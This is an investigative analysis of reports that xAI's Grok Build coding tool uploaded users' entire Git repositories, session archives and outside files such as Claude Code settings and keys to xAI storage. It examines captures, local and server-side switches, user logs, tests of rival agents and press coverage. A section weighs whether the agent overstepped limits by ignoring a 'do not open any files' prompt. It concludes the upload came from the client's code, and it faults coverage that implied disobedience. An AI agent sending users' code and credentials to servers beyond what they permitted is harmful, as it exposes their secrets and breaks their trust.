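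The recipient can find the secrets in `keys.txt` without knowing that the file ever existed. The command `git log -p` prints the changes made in each commit, including deleted lines, and the recipient can search that output for words such as "key" or "password". Someone who scans only the visible folder would miss these secrets.

Penligent says old versions can contain sensitive material such as customer identifiers, internal server names, and security bugs that developers fixed before a public release, as well as passwords. Commits usually carry their authors' names and email addresses too.

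According to Penligent's summary of Git's documentation, a bundle omits the repository's local configuration, its hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), and any changes the developer has not committed. It also omits files that Git has ignored from the start. If the shop's developer had put `keys.txt` on the ignore list before saving version 1, the key would not have been in the bundle.

The uploads could include secrets deleted from the current files, because those secrets remain in the Git history. A secret deleted from the history itself would normally be missing from the bundle. Some of the coverage gets this wrong. *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* repeats a phrase from The Register, a technology news site, which wrote that the uploads included "secrets deleted from history".

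Developers remove a secret from the history in a separate step, using tools such as `git filter-repo`. In the shop example, the tool would write a new version 1 without `keys.txt` and a new version 2 that points to it. The branch would then lead only to the new versions, and a bundle made from it would not contain the key. The old version 1 could still get into a bundle if another branch or a tag (a permanent label for a particular version) still pointed to it. Rewriting the history in July would not change a copy that Grok Build had uploaded in June, so the developer would still have to replace the key.

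Cereblab reports reproducing the recovery of a file the agent was told not to open, but it does not report recovering a deleted secret from either bundle. Both markers were in files that still existed in the newest version, and the only detail cereblab gives about the older versions is that `cereblab_api` had four commits. *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), an article from the Chinese computer trade publication CBINEWS, nevertheless states that the uploaded history contained keys deleted months earlier and that cereblab reproduced this with a second repository.

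The danger to deleted secrets is therefore inferred from how Git works, though the inference is very safe. Cereblab could have demonstrated it in a few minutes by committing a fake key, deleting it in the next commit and looking for it in the captured bundle.

### The prompt and the upload code

The prompt told the model not to access any files, but the model has no direct access to the disk, so the upload does not show that it ignored the instruction. *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), an entry in the public AI incident database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, encourages readers to think that it did. In the entry's AI-generated summary, the tool uploaded repositories "even when instructed not to access certain files", although the instruction covered all files.

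If the model had returned an instruction to open the planted file despite the prompt, the client would have sent the file's text back through the model channel. Cereblab had checked for this in the control run of the secrets test, which used a nearly identical prompt, and found no trace of the unopened file in the model channel. It doesn't say whether it made the same check in the bundle runs. Penligent lists the marker's absence from the model channel among the facts this test established, but that result seems to come from the control run, which used a different file.

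The name `never_read_canary.txt` partly rests on the assumption that the model didn't open the file. The model probably replied "OK" and opened nothing, though cereblab doesn't quote its reply. *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an editorial from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, argues that the capture shows a repository leaving through a separate storage channel, but not what the model did.

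There is good evidence that the client made the upload without direction from the model. Cereblab found source file names in the program, including an `upload` folder with components named `manifest`, `trace` and `turn`, and a status message that reads "collecting workspace files". xAI's developers wrote this code in advance. In the 12 GB session, the uploads also continued after the server had begun refusing requests to the model, which would be hard to explain if the model had been directing them.

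Nothing in the capture suggests that the model had the client run Git commands and send a bundle somewhere, although this is possible in theory. The model would have had to do this unprompted in two projects and use the client's own storage channel both times.

Users may see little difference between the agent opening a file and Grok Build uploading it. Someone who types "do not read or open any files" probably thinks of Grok Build as one product, and that product read every tracked file and sent it to xAI. The Hacker News accurately writes that the researcher recovered a file the agent "had been told in plain terms not to open", but many readers will take this to mean that the agent opened the file anyway.

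Whether the upload came from a disobedient model or from xAI's upload code affects who was responsible and what could have prevented it. The upload code was a product decision by xAI, and a perfectly obedient model would not have changed the outcome. If the cause had been a disobedient model, it might have behaved differently the next time, and its developers could have tried to train the fault out of it. A firmer prompt would not have stopped the upload code unless the code checked the prompt, and there is no sign that it did. Users needed a setting that the code checked before it sent anything.

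## The settings tests: which controls stopped the upload

Cereblab tested two of the Grok Build settings that looked as if they might keep a repository on the developer's machine. A GitHub user called wetlink, commenting below the report, tested the switches in the client's local configuration, and in those tests they stopped the uploads. For everyone else, the uploads stopped when xAI changed its server-side flags, which are settings the client fetches from xAI's servers.

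| Control | Who sets it | What it governs | What testing showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | The user, on grok.com | Training on the user's data | Client uploaded the repository with it off |
| `/privacy` | The user, in the client | Keeping of coding data | Does not block sending, according to cereblab |
| Permission rules | The user or an employer | What the model can have the client do | No test against the upload |
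| ZDR | A team's administrator | Keeping of the team's data | No test |
| `disable_codebase_upload` in the local configuration file | The user | Repository uploads | Blocked them in wetlink's test |
| Telemetry environment variables | The user | Session archives | Turned them off in wetlink's tests |
| Server-side flags | xAI | Repository uploads and session archives | Both stopped after the flags changed |

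### The "Improve the model" switch

The switch that controls whether xAI can train on a consumer's data is in the data settings on grok.com. Turning it off affects only later data. Cereblab turned it off before the run that produced the 47-file bundle, and Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository.

Cereblab also read the settings that xAI's server sent to the client from `/v1/settings`. They still included `trace_upload_enabled: true` and `upload_enabled: true` (a trace is a record of an agent's session). Judging by their names, these values turned uploading on, and the switch on the website had evidently not changed them.

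Cereblab writes that the client uploads the repository "the same way" with the switch on or off, which goes a little beyond the tests. The run at default settings used a 12-gigabyte repository and a free account, while the run with the switch off used a small project and a paid account. A proper comparison would have changed only the switch. Still, the second run shows that turning the switch off did not prevent the upload. It can't show whether the switch prevented training, because any training would happen inside xAI.

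A company without permission to train on code can still collect it and keep it for years. *Security*, xAI's page of answers for customers, covers requests sent through the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses xAI's models. xAI stores these requests for 30 days by default, in case it has to investigate misuse, and says it doesn't train on them. If a customer refuses only training, a copy of their code, and any passwords in it, is still on someone else's servers. Refusing collection protects more, since xAI can't train on code it never receives.

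The Hacker News draws the same distinction and adds that xAI exposed only the training control to users. This is nearly right, but the client also had local switches that users could change if they knew where to find them.

### /privacy and zero data retention

The `/privacy` command in Grok Build lets developers see or change whether xAI keeps their coding data. In a 14 July update, cereblab reported that it had tested the command and found that it controls retention but does not block what the client sends.

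The update gives no details of the test, including its date. The storage uploads stopped on 13 July, so a test after that could not show whether `/privacy` blocked them. It could show only that Grok Build still sent files to the model, which it must do to work.

This leaves unresolved xAI's claim, reported in Appwrite's *Grok Build is now open source*, that it always honoured a user's choice to disable data upload. The claim could be true if opting out through `/privacy` made the server return `trace_upload_enabled: false` for that account. A commenter named Dhravya searched the program with Claude Code's help and found that the command sets a separate value, `codingDataRetentionOptOut`, but could not tell whether this also changed the server's flag. Traffic intercepted from an opted-out account before 13 July would settle the question, if anyone saved any.

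It's unclear when users got the command. Cereblab says xAI added it after the report came out, but wetlink, who was running version 0.2.93, was already recommending it on 13 July.

Later code supports cereblab's description. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 5da6962e4adb* (2026) lists changes in the source code that xAI published on 28 July. By then `/privacy` opened a setting labelled "Coding data, retention, and training" but did not change the `trace_upload` setting. A user could therefore opt out of retention while trace uploads stayed on, at least in the client's settings.

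ZDR is also a promise about what data xAI keeps. A company's administrator turns it on for a whole team, so individual subscribers can't use it. xAI's June guide for companies says that requests from ZDR customers go through a separate service identity that skips logging, and that xAI keeps no prompts or code "at the inference layer". That layer is where the model runs, but the archives went to storage. The guide also says, in general terms, that ZDR applies when a team uses Grok Build. The current version of xAI's customer page specifically covers "trace or code data".

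Cereblab used consumer accounts, so it did not test this promise. A ZDR customer could have intercepted their own traffic to see whether the client made storage requests, but not whether xAI discarded the contents. xAI includes a header in each API response that gives the team's ZDR status, but this confirms only that the setting is on. The same page advises most customers not to turn ZDR on, because it disables features that depend on stored data.

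### Permission rules and the sandbox

A permission rule can allow an action, block it or make the client ask first, and a block overrides the other two. xAI's guide says these rules control which actions the model can have the client carry out. The client's own code uploaded the repository without direction from the model, so the upload was not one of those actions. A rule against reading a file would therefore have kept the file out of the conversation but probably not out of the uploaded bundle. This is an inference from the design, because cereblab tested an instruction in the prompt, not a permission rule.

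The sandbox is stricter because it uses the operating system to restrict the whole program, regardless of the model's output. It is off by default. xAI's *Reference*, the public list of Grok Build's settings, shows how to make the sandbox block every file named `.env`. That should stop the client from reading the file in the project folder, but it would not keep a committed `.env` file out of a bundle, because Git stores its own copy under a different name.

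According to the same xAI list, the agent's search and read tools skip files that Git ignores only if the developer turns on `respect_gitignore`, which defaults to `false`.

### The retests of 13 July

On 13 July cereblab ran version 0.2.93 six more times, and The Hacker News reports that none of the runs produced a request to `/v1/storage`. The settings from xAI's server now included `disable_codebase_upload: true`, and `trace_upload_enabled` had changed from `true` to `false`.

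xAI almost certainly switched the uploads off from its own side. Grok Build uploaded repositories before 13 July and stopped on that day, while the settings it received from xAI changed in just the way that would make it stop. An update to the client is an unlikely cause because the version number had not changed, although Grok Build checks for updates whenever it starts unless the user turns this off.

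The six runs alone could not rule out that xAI had done this only for cereblab's account, which would have made the problem seem fixed. According to The Hacker News, the developer Peter Dedene then reported that the server returned the same flag for his account. Wetlink's client also recorded on 13 July that the server had turned trace uploads off. Three accounts are good evidence of a general change, but they don't establish that it reached everyone. CBINEWS quotes cereblab as saying, more confidently, that the switch applied to all users, whether or not they had opted out.

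Cereblab credits `disable_codebase_upload` with stopping the uploads. This is probably right for the repository copies. But the retests found no storage requests of any kind, so the session archives had stopped too. In wetlink's tests of the matching local settings, `disable_codebase_upload` controlled only the repository copies, and the trace setting controlled the archives. xAI probably needed both changes to stop all storage requests. Both had taken effect by the time of the retests, so the retests can't show what each change did on its own.

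The Hacker News cites a separate analysis that found the upload code still in version 0.2.99 of the client, disabled by the server's flag. xAI could therefore have resumed the uploads without releasing an update or asking users to do anything, which is why some developers wanted a switch they controlled themselves.

### Wetlink's tests of the local switches

A developer can set local switches in the client's configuration file, `~/.grok/config.toml`, or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A commenter called tomholford posted a list of likely settings for both, without saying whether he had tested them. Wetlink tested them on a second Mac with an identical copy of 0.2.93.

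The main result concerned `disable_codebase_upload`, which a user can set in the `[harness]` section of the configuration file. Wetlink forced uploads on with an environment variable, then ran the client with this key set to `true`. The client logged that it had skipped the repository upload, and it put nothing in the upload queue. Wetlink called the key a "hard veto", meaning the client checks it last and nothing earlier can override it.

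The uploads had to be forced on because xAI had already turned them off. Otherwise, the client would have uploaded nothing, whether or not the key worked.

A message in the program also supports this. Verdent, a software vendor, quotes a commenter who found the words "Codebase upload skipped: disabled by config", followed by the name of the key. The message shows that xAI built both the upload and a way to turn it off, but not that the switch works.

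It took wetlink two attempts to work out which settings turned off the session archives. At first, wetlink reported that setting either of two environment variables, `GROK_TELEMETRY_TRACE_UPLOAD` and `GROK_TELEMETRY_ENABLED`, to `false` turned them off, but that the client silently ignored the matching keys in the configuration file. Had the client done this, a developer could have set the keys and wrongly believed that the archives had stopped.

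Later the same day wetlink retracted this. The test had run with telemetry variables already present in the environment, and those take priority over the file. With a clean environment, the log showed uploads disabled and named the configuration file as the source of the setting. Wetlink's corrected order of precedence is the environment first, then the configuration file, then xAI's server. For session archives, it works like this:

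| Environment variable | Configuration file | xAI's server | Archive uploaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | On | Yes |
| Not set | Off | On | No |
| Off | On | On | No |
| On | Off | Off | Yes |

In the last row, a leftover variable overrides both the developer's choice in the file and xAI's decision to stop the uploads. Someone who didn't know about the variable would naturally conclude from this result that the client was ignoring the file.

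xAI's June guide describes a stronger option for employers, a file called `requirements.toml` in which a company can fix settings so that the environment, the user's configuration file and xAI's server can't change them. The guide gives disabling telemetry as an example. A company that had disabled telemetry this way before July may have blocked the session archives without knowing they existed. It is less certain that this would also have blocked the repository copies, because wetlink found that they had a separate switch.

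Wetlink published the settings as a package with a script that checks whether they work. The script fails if it can't observe the client making a decision, or if the decision came from xAI's server. A simpler script that looked only for uploads would have passed on any machine after 13 July. Wetlink recommended rerunning its script after every update, since a new version could change what the settings mean. Environment variables set in a wrapper (a small script that starts the program) also have no effect when someone starts the program directly.

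The results wetlink quotes come from the client's logs, which are weaker evidence than intercepted traffic because the client generates them itself. There is no particular reason to distrust the logs here, but a traffic capture showing no storage requests while uploads were forced on would have been stronger evidence.

Cereblab reported finding no setting that disabled the upload, but acknowledged that it had not tried every configuration. Wetlink's tests show that the same version did have such a setting, though an ordinary user was unlikely to find it.

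### Documentation and consent

The install script and quickstart materials, the only documentation cereblab checked, mentioned neither the uploads nor the queue on the user's disk. In the correction, however, wetlink noted that the two telemetry keys were in a configuration guide that came with the program. So xAI had told users, in a place few would look, that they could turn off "trace upload". A developer who read this might have guessed that it meant a log of the session, which by wetlink's account is roughly what the keys controlled. The key for the repository copies, `disable_codebase_upload`, is harder to find. xAI's public list of settings has well over a hundred entries but includes neither that key nor the two telemetry keys.

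The June guide for companies could also mislead a careful reader. It lists `storage.googleapis.com`, Google's storage address, only as a fallback source for downloading the program, and says companies can block it without affecting core functions. In cereblab's 3-gigabyte run, the client sent the repository to that address.

xAI's consumer privacy policy does say that the company may use data to improve its models. Cereblab acknowledges this but argues that a broad statement about training doesn't inform anyone that a coding tool will copy their repository. That seems right. A reader of such a policy would think of the conversation with the model, and most of what Grok Build uploaded had never been part of one.

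The Next Web makes the more serious charge that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. Cereblab's report doesn't say this. xAI's June guide lists file content among the things the client sends to the model, so if xAI's marketing did make such a promise, the guide contradicted it, and the promise was false for the model channel as well.

Gergely objects that xAI neither asked developers to opt in nor notified them. Cereblab also wanted the default to be off. CBINEWS quotes it saying that `/privacy` works one session at a time, and that no developer should have to keep opting out to stop their code from going to someone else's server. Collecting error reports by default might be justified, or even session records if users knew about them, because few users volunteer diagnostic data and a company with a two-month-old product needs a lot of it to find faults. That is a poor reason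 to copy years of commit history, and an opt-out is of little use to people who don't know that anything is being collected.

xAI has since moved toward asking first, but the consent screen on xAI's customer page concerns only what the company keeps, and trace uploads did not disappear from the client. Notes on a later release, published by Tech Dev Notes, describe changes that let the program finish any pending trace uploads before it closes.

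## Evidence from other users and tests of rival tools

Cereblab captured the uploads in test sessions on its own Mac. Some other people who had used Grok Build for ordinary work later checked its logs or ran their own tests. Their results suggest that the uploads were routine, but most of them come from the client's own records, which are weaker evidence than intercepted requests.

### Logs from ordinary use

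The most detailed account comes from wetlink, who had also tested the local switches. Grok Build logs its activity in a file on the user's disk, `~/.grok/logs/unified.jsonl`. In a comment below cereblab's report, wetlink described finding 339 entries named `repo_state.upload.enqueued` in that file, covering four repositories and all from before wetlink had changed any settings. On each turn the client had prepared archives called `before_codebase.tar.gz` and `after_codebase.tar.gz`, whose names suggest they were copies of the project before and after the agent's work. If each archive had its own entry, the entries would represent about 170 turns.

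"Enqueued" means that the client put an archive in line to be sent, not that xAI received it, so cereblab declined to use the queue as evidence. Wetlink mentions no entries for completed uploads.

Most of the archives probably reached xAI. Wetlink was running a program file identical to cereblab's, and xAI's server had accepted every storage request in cereblab's 12-gigabyte run. Unlike cereblab's captures, the log shows the client repeatedly preparing copies during somebody's real work.

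The Stack summarized the accounts of two other users, both unnamed, who said they had checked their logs and seen what they believed were private repositories being uploaded without their knowledge. If they were reading the same kind of log entry as wetlink, their evidence has the same weakness.

Gergely reported that Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, separately tracked the upload function and found that it stopped when xAI changed a remote flag. Eklund also wrote that xAI seemed to be collecting entire repositories and must have petabytes of them. The claim about entire repositories agrees with cereblab's captures, but the petabyte figure is a guess, since nobody outside xAI could see how much was in the bucket.

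Another commenter below cereblab's report blamed Grok Build for leaked keys and a MacBook that would no longer start. The commenter claimed to have saved forensic data but posted none of it, and nothing in cereblab's findings would explain a broken computer.

All these people came forward because they thought they had found something, so their reports can't show what share of users the uploads affected. Axios noted that it was unclear how many users and which versions were affected.

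### The home-directory reports

In one of wetlink's logged sessions, the path of the "repository" was the user's entire home directory, the folder that holds a person's documents, photos and other files, including hidden folders where programs store settings and keys. This is an easy mistake to make because a new terminal window normally opens in the home directory, so anyone who types `grok` without first moving to a project folder starts the agent there.

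Willison quotes a user who reported doing this and seeing Grok Build upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". SSH keys are files that let their owner log in to servers without a password, and anyone with a copy can use them unless the owner has set a passphrase. Password managers normally encrypt their databases, so a thief would still need the master password. Documents and photos usually aren't encrypted.

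Willison gives no log, file list or upload size for this case. The user may have watched files leave over the network or seen only a list of files that the client had queued. "Everything" is also hard to take literally, because uploading 200 gigabytes of photos and videos at 20 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. But the files most dangerous to leak are small, and one of the 75 MB chunks that cereblab recorded could hold thousands of sets of SSH keys.

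It isn't clear whether this user and wetlink describe two separate cases or the same one.

### A Claude Code key in a forced upload

A Chinese blogger found in a test that Grok Build could also upload files from outside the project. The Chinese technology site Huxiu published the test in *我只让Grok回复一个单词，它就把我整个代码库都偷走了* ("I only asked Grok to reply with one word, and it stole my whole codebase", 2026).

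The blogger had Codex do much of the work. They installed version 0.2.93 from xAI's official package and checked that its Apple signature belonged to X.AI Corporation, which ruled out an unofficial package with a similar name. They then made a test repository containing invented data and told Grok to reply with one word and use no tools.

The first run uploaded no code. The settings from xAI's server had telemetry on but repository uploads off, and the client logged that it had skipped the upload. The article came out on the morning of 13 July, and the blogger believed that a test two hours earlier would have found uploads on by default.

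The blogger then switched the uploads on by hand and repeated the task. This time the client uploaded `before_codebase` and `after_codebase` archives of the fake test repository, along with the conversation, settings and logs. It also uploaded files from outside the repository: the blogger's `~/.claude.json`, other settings for Claude Code, general instructions for agents, and more than 30 "skill" files, which contain instructions for particular jobs. One of the uploaded files, `settings.local.json`, contained a real API key for Miaoda, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu.

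Huxiu's article gives a plausible explanation. Grok Build reads Claude Code's settings when it starts, so that people switching from Claude Code don't have to set everything up again. The upload code then collected every file Grok Build had read during the session, wherever it was on the disk, and labelled it `supplemental_file`. Cereblab found the name of a source file, `file_access_tracker.rs`, in the program, which fits this account.

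A forced upload shows what the client could do, but not what it did for ordinary customers, because the blogger's override might have turned on something that xAI had left off. One sign that xAI had already turned it on is that the metadata file cereblab copied from its own upload queue before the shut-off listed a folder named `supplemental` among the destinations in xAI's bucket. The client was therefore already preparing files for that folder without any override, although cereblab doesn't mention any files from outside the project.

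The blogger describes checking logs and a list of uploaded files rather than intercepting traffic, so the evidence that xAI's server accepted the key is also weaker than cereblab's evidence for the bundles. Still, anyone who had used both tools before 13 July would have been wise to replace any keys in their Claude Code settings, even if they had only opened Grok Build in an empty test project.

### Untracked and ignored files

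Cereblab recovered Git bundles, which can hold only what Git has saved. The Hacker News writes that an ignored file that was never committed "stayed out of the bundle". This follows from how Git works, but it isn't a test result. Penligent cautions that another part of the program could still collect such a file.

The archives in wetlink's log may have been that other part. A `tar.gz` file is a compressed archive that can contain any files, and its name doesn't show how the client chose them. The client could have packed everything in the folder, including ignored `.env` files, or only the files Git tracked. The archive might even have contained a Git bundle.

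The words "before" and "after" make some of these more likely than others. Two copies of a project are useful for seeing what the agent changed, and agents often leave their changes uncommitted so that the developer can review them. Suppose Grok Build corrects `invoice_total` in the online shop and writes a new test file, `test_refunds.py`. When the turn ends, neither change is in a commit, and Git isn't tracking the new file. Bundles of the developer's own commits, made before and after the turn, would contain the same code. The second archive would have to include the new file to record the agent's work, so the archives probably included at least some untracked files. They would not have needed to include ignored files, which are mostly libraries, logs and secrets.

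The home-directory reports bear on the same question. A bundle can be made only from a repository, and most home directories aren't repositories. Some developers track their settings files there with Git, but hardly anyone would commit a photo collection or a password database. If the user Willison quotes did see those files being uploaded, the client must have packed untracked files straight from the disk. That report would be the best evidence on the question, but it is also the most poorly documented. Wetlink's entry is better documented but contains only a path. If that home directory was a repository that tracked only a few settings files, the archive could have been tiny.

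| Kind of file | Git bundle | `before_codebase` and `after_codebase` archives | Supplemental files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked by Git | Yes | Almost certainly | If Grok Build read it |
| New and not yet added to Git | No | Probably | If Grok Build read it |
| Ignored and never committed | No | Unknown | If Grok Build read it |
| Deleted, but in the history | Yes | Only if they included Git's own data | No |
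| Outside the project folder | No | Probably not | Yes, in the forced run |

The last column applies the blogger's explanation to each kind of file. If that explanation is right, adding a `.env` file to Git's ignore list did not protect the file once Grok Build had read it.

Git's hidden subfolder can hold old versions that no branch points to any more, because Git keeps them for a while before deleting them. A bundle of the current branches leaves these versions out, but an archive of the whole folder would also have included them, along with any password that the developer had recently removed from the history.

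Cereblab mentions only source files, but the manifest it published from its first attempt at the unopened-file test might also include downloaded libraries or other ignored files. If it does, the client had at least listed them for upload.

On 13 July, when the blogger could still force Grok Build to upload, a simple test for ignored files would have been to put a marker in one and check whether the marker appeared in the archive. The blogger doesn't report looking for one. The source code that xAI later released is little help, because The Stochastic Parrot searched one version of it and found no mention of a Git bundle.

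### Cereblab's comparison with rival tools

One commenter asked cereblab to run the same analysis on other coding agents, to confirm that the behaviour was peculiar to Grok. Cereblab compared Grok Build with three rivals, and The Hacker News reported the results. Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none in an idle test, but a usage quota cut short its run on a realistic task.

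The idle test is still useful because Grok Build had uploaded a whole repository when told only to reply "OK", and a tool that worked the same way should have done so too. Without the missing run, however, cereblab's comparison does not rule out that Gemini uploads code only after the agent has opened or changed something.

The Hacker News concludes that collecting the whole workspace "was specific to Grok Build". That is fair for the four tools compared, apart from the gap in Gemini's results, but there are many other coding agents, such as Cursor, which another commenter wanted to see tested. Gergely goes further, writing that Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode have never violated users' trust in this way. He cites no test for this, and cereblab's reported comparison did not include OpenCode.

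Rival tools could also have server-side switches like xAI's, so a test that finds no repository upload applies only to the account and day tested. Verdent argues that users can't verify any closed-source coding agent without this kind of traffic analysis, and gives Claude Code and Codex as examples. Codex is a poor example because OpenAI publishes its source code. Anyone can search that code for an upload function, although Willison counted 950,933 lines of Rust in it.

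A rival tool that doesn't upload repositories can still send data its users don't know about. The blogger in Huxiu had previously written about an invisible character that Claude Code put in its instructions to the model, which the blogger believed served to identify users in China. The blogger objected to the secrecy but thought the character did almost no harm, because it carried none of the user's code.

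### The October repeat

The Stochastic Parrot published a newer comparison on 4 October 2026. The outlet describes itself as machine-run and lists the AI model Claude Opus 5 as the article's judge. Anthropic makes both that model and Claude Code, one of the tools tested. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the work, though the main results are counts that leave little room for judgement.

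The outlet tested Claude Code 2.1.270, Codex CLI 0.147.0 and Gemini CLI 0.55.1 three times each. It planted canaries in four places and searched every request for them and for the signature of a Git bundle. It found neither in any of the nine runs. The only large request outside the model traffic came from Codex, which sent about 400 KB of usage measurements to an OpenAI server. The request contained the measurements' names but no file contents.

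A bundle begins with a line of plain text that identifies it, so a search for that line should catch an upload like the ones cereblab recovered. The search could miss an archive like `after_codebase.tar.gz`, which doesn't start with that line. A search for the canaries would miss it too unless the tester unpacked the archive, because compression would hide them. The check for large requests could catch some of these archives, but it might miss one made from a small test project.

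The Stochastic Parrot acknowledges that it used one prompt, one machine and default settings. Three runs are enough to catch a tool that uploads the project in every session, as Grok Build apparently did, but they would miss a tool that uploaded code in one session out of ten about 73 per cent of the time.

The model traffic contained no canaries, which also suggests that the agents opened none of the marked files. The nine runs therefore seem closer to cereblab's idle test than to ordinary programming, and they don't replace the realistic Gemini run that the quota interrupted in July.

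## How the report was published and covered, 10 to 15 July 2026

xAI switched the uploads off before most of the press had written about them. Cereblab's report spread first on GitHub and X, then among Chinese readers, and reached the larger English-language outlets around Tuesday 14 July. By then nobody could watch the uploads happen by default, so reporters depended heavily on cereblab's document, which cereblab had revised along the way.

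### The publication date

Cereblab posted the report as a gist, GitHub's format for sharing a single document. GitHub shows no publication date for the gist, only that it was last active on 14 August 2026. The earliest exact date in cereblab's text is 14 July, for an update. Journalists and bloggers gave four different publication dates, from Friday 10 July to Monday 13 July.

Cereblab probably captured Grok Build's uploads on Friday, 10 July. Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, gave that date as the day the finding was published. Eight days later, Hyrax's *Grok Build's SSH Key Theft* (2026) gave it instead as the day the researcher ran Grok Build through a proxy. Huxiu's timeline also dates the capture to 10 July.

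ThreatCluster's *Grok Build CLI Exposes User Data by Uploading Entire Git Repositories*, a page that collects news stories on the same subject, also dates publication to 10 July. Its timeline isn't very reliable. It dates the server-side fix to 14 July, but cereblab's retests had found the uploads off a day earlier. It also dates other users' confirmation of the uploads to 10 July, although wetlink's confirmation below the gist is from 13 July.

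The Verge's report, *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase*, says that cereblab published its findings on Monday, 13 July, but that date is too late. Huxiu ran an article discussing the findings at 10 a.m. that day in Beijing, when it was 3 a.m. in London and 7 p.m. on Sunday in California. By then, the blogger who wrote the article had already read about the uploads, tested the client and written up the results.

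The remaining possible dates for the gist are Saturday 11 July and Sunday 12 July. The Stack says Saturday, while The Next Web and CBINEWS say Sunday, as does The Register in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. Both could be right, because 9 p.m. on Saturday in California is 5 a.m. on Sunday in London. Saturday is a slightly better guess for the first posting, because a reporter who heard about the gist on Sunday could easily have assumed it was posted that day, and it's harder to see why The Stack would have given a date that was too early.

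The Register's account seems to have become muddled as other outlets repeated it. ThreatCluster, Slashdot and The Verge all credit The Register, but ThreatCluster gives the day as Friday, Slashdot, the only one to quote The Register directly, gives Sunday, and The Verge gives Monday.

The gist that people read now also differs from what cereblab first wrote. Cereblab wrote some passages before it upgraded to a paid account and others afterward. Its best evidence, the recovered bundle, came late, and cereblab says it closed "the one open gap" in the evidence. It is unclear whether any public version lacked the bundle. If one did, its readers saw an argument based mainly on the volume of data. Cereblab must have captured the bundle before xAI changed its settings, because the server was still returning `trace_upload_enabled: true` at the time.

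### Whether xAI had advance notice

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company first and give it some weeks to fix the problem, so that attackers can't exploit it in the meantime. Cereblab mentions no contact with xAI before publication, and neither The Hacker News nor Axios reports any. There may still have been some, but researchers who give notice normally include the dates in their report to avoid being criticized for giving none, and cereblab took care to answer several other criticisms.

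The usual reason for notifying a company before publishing was weak here, because cereblab had found something xAI built on purpose, and publishing a storage bucket's name doesn't let strangers open it. Users could protect themselves only if someone told them about the uploads. If cereblab had first written to xAI privately, the company might have switched the uploads off from its servers before anyone else could see them. Even with immediate publication, others had only a short time to see them, as the blogger in Huxiu's article found.

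A few days' notice with a fixed publication date might still have brought an explanation from xAI, or at least a refusal to give one, and cereblab could have published either. After the story broke, xAI invited researchers to report security problems to its bug bounty programme, which pays $100 to $20,000 depending on severity, according to the Register passage on Slashdot. Such programmes are designed for faults the company doesn't know about, so this one probably wouldn't have helped much with an upload system that xAI's own engineers had written.

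### From GitHub to the press

The report's early spread is poorly documented. Gergely writes that it went viral but gives no view count. The Chinese blogger first heard of the uploads on Sunday evening from a post on X and nearly ignored it, because it had very few views and the claim seemed too extreme for a serious company. According to the timeline later in the same Huxiu article, a post by the user mylifcc, apparently the same one, spread quickly.

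That post described Grok Build packing the working folder before and after every task. Such paired copies are prominent in wetlink's logs, but cereblab's report mentions only the name of the "after" archive, as text found in the program. The blogger may therefore have drawn on someone else's examination of the client. The blogger thought cereblab was probably the first to discover the uploads.

Chinese readers already had a reason to be interested, because the same blogger's earlier article on the hidden marker in Claude Code had been popular. The new article compared that case with Grok Build's at length. The blogger published it on the messaging service WeChat, and Huxiu republished it with a note that the views were the author's own.

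The timing of that article also shows that xAI acted before the English-language press covered the finding. The article described a server response, saved by cereblab and dated 13 July, in which uploads were off. At the time it was still Sunday 12 July throughout the United States, which is consistent with xAI's later statement that it had changed its default on 12 July. According to Axios, xAI made its first public statement on Monday. CBINEWS instead reported that xAI spoke first and cereblab confirmed the change hours later. It may mean a later post by cereblab, because the saved response came before xAI's statement.

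The gist and the posts about it on X are the most likely reason xAI acted on Sunday, because the change came so soon after them, but the actual reason is not known.

On Monday and Tuesday the argument moved to X, where xAI and Musk posted their replies. Some critics were sympathetic to them. Gergely reports that Eklund, the Amazon engineer who had tracked the upload function, began his complaint to Musk by calling himself a "huge fan". Below the gist, one commenter asked whether the whole thing had to be a mistake.

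Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called the news "concerning", a word Musk often uses on X about things he disapproves of. Gergely reads the post as a hint at the merits of Codex, OpenAI's open-source agent. Altman had a commercial interest, and his post added no evidence. A few hours later, Musk promised to publish Grok Build's source code. Gergely says xAI released it a day later. The release was on 15 July, so the exchange probably took place on 14 July. Gergely thinks Altman's remark influenced Musk. The timing fits, although xAI's own users were also putting pressure on Musk.

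Press coverage followed on 14 and 15 July. The Hacker News published the fullest English account, *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026), on 14 July. That evening the Turkish technology site ShiftDelete published a short piece by Hasırcıoğlu (2026), *Grok Verileri Sızdırıyor* ("Grok is leaking data"). CBINEWS covered the story in China on the morning of 15 July. Later that day attention shifted to the released source code, which Willison (2026) began to examine immediately.

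Several outlets added something to what cereblab had published:

| Outlet or writer | Main addition |
|---|---|
| Huxiu | The blogger's own test, with uploads switched on by hand |
| The Hacker News | A second developer's result and xAI's statements |
| Axios | xAI's and Musk's statements, and a list of open questions |
| The Stack | Accounts from two users who had checked their logs |
| CBINEWS | Cereblab's objection to xAI's advice about `/privacy` |
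| Gergely | Eklund's findings, Altman's exchange with Musk, and a critique of the design |

The Verge took its account of the findings from The Register and added Musk's response. Neither The Hacker News nor Axios describes a test of its own. Nearly all the technical detail came from one person's captures, so the multiple news reports were not independent confirmations. The only separate evidence was the blogger's test and the users' logs.

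### Where the coverage departed from the source

Cereblab put one caveat in the summary at the top of the report, that the report did not prove xAI trained on the data. Most of the other caveats come near the end, in a section on what the report did not prove. The summary did not mention that cereblab had lost the logs for three of the four repository sizes, or that it had not tried every type of account.

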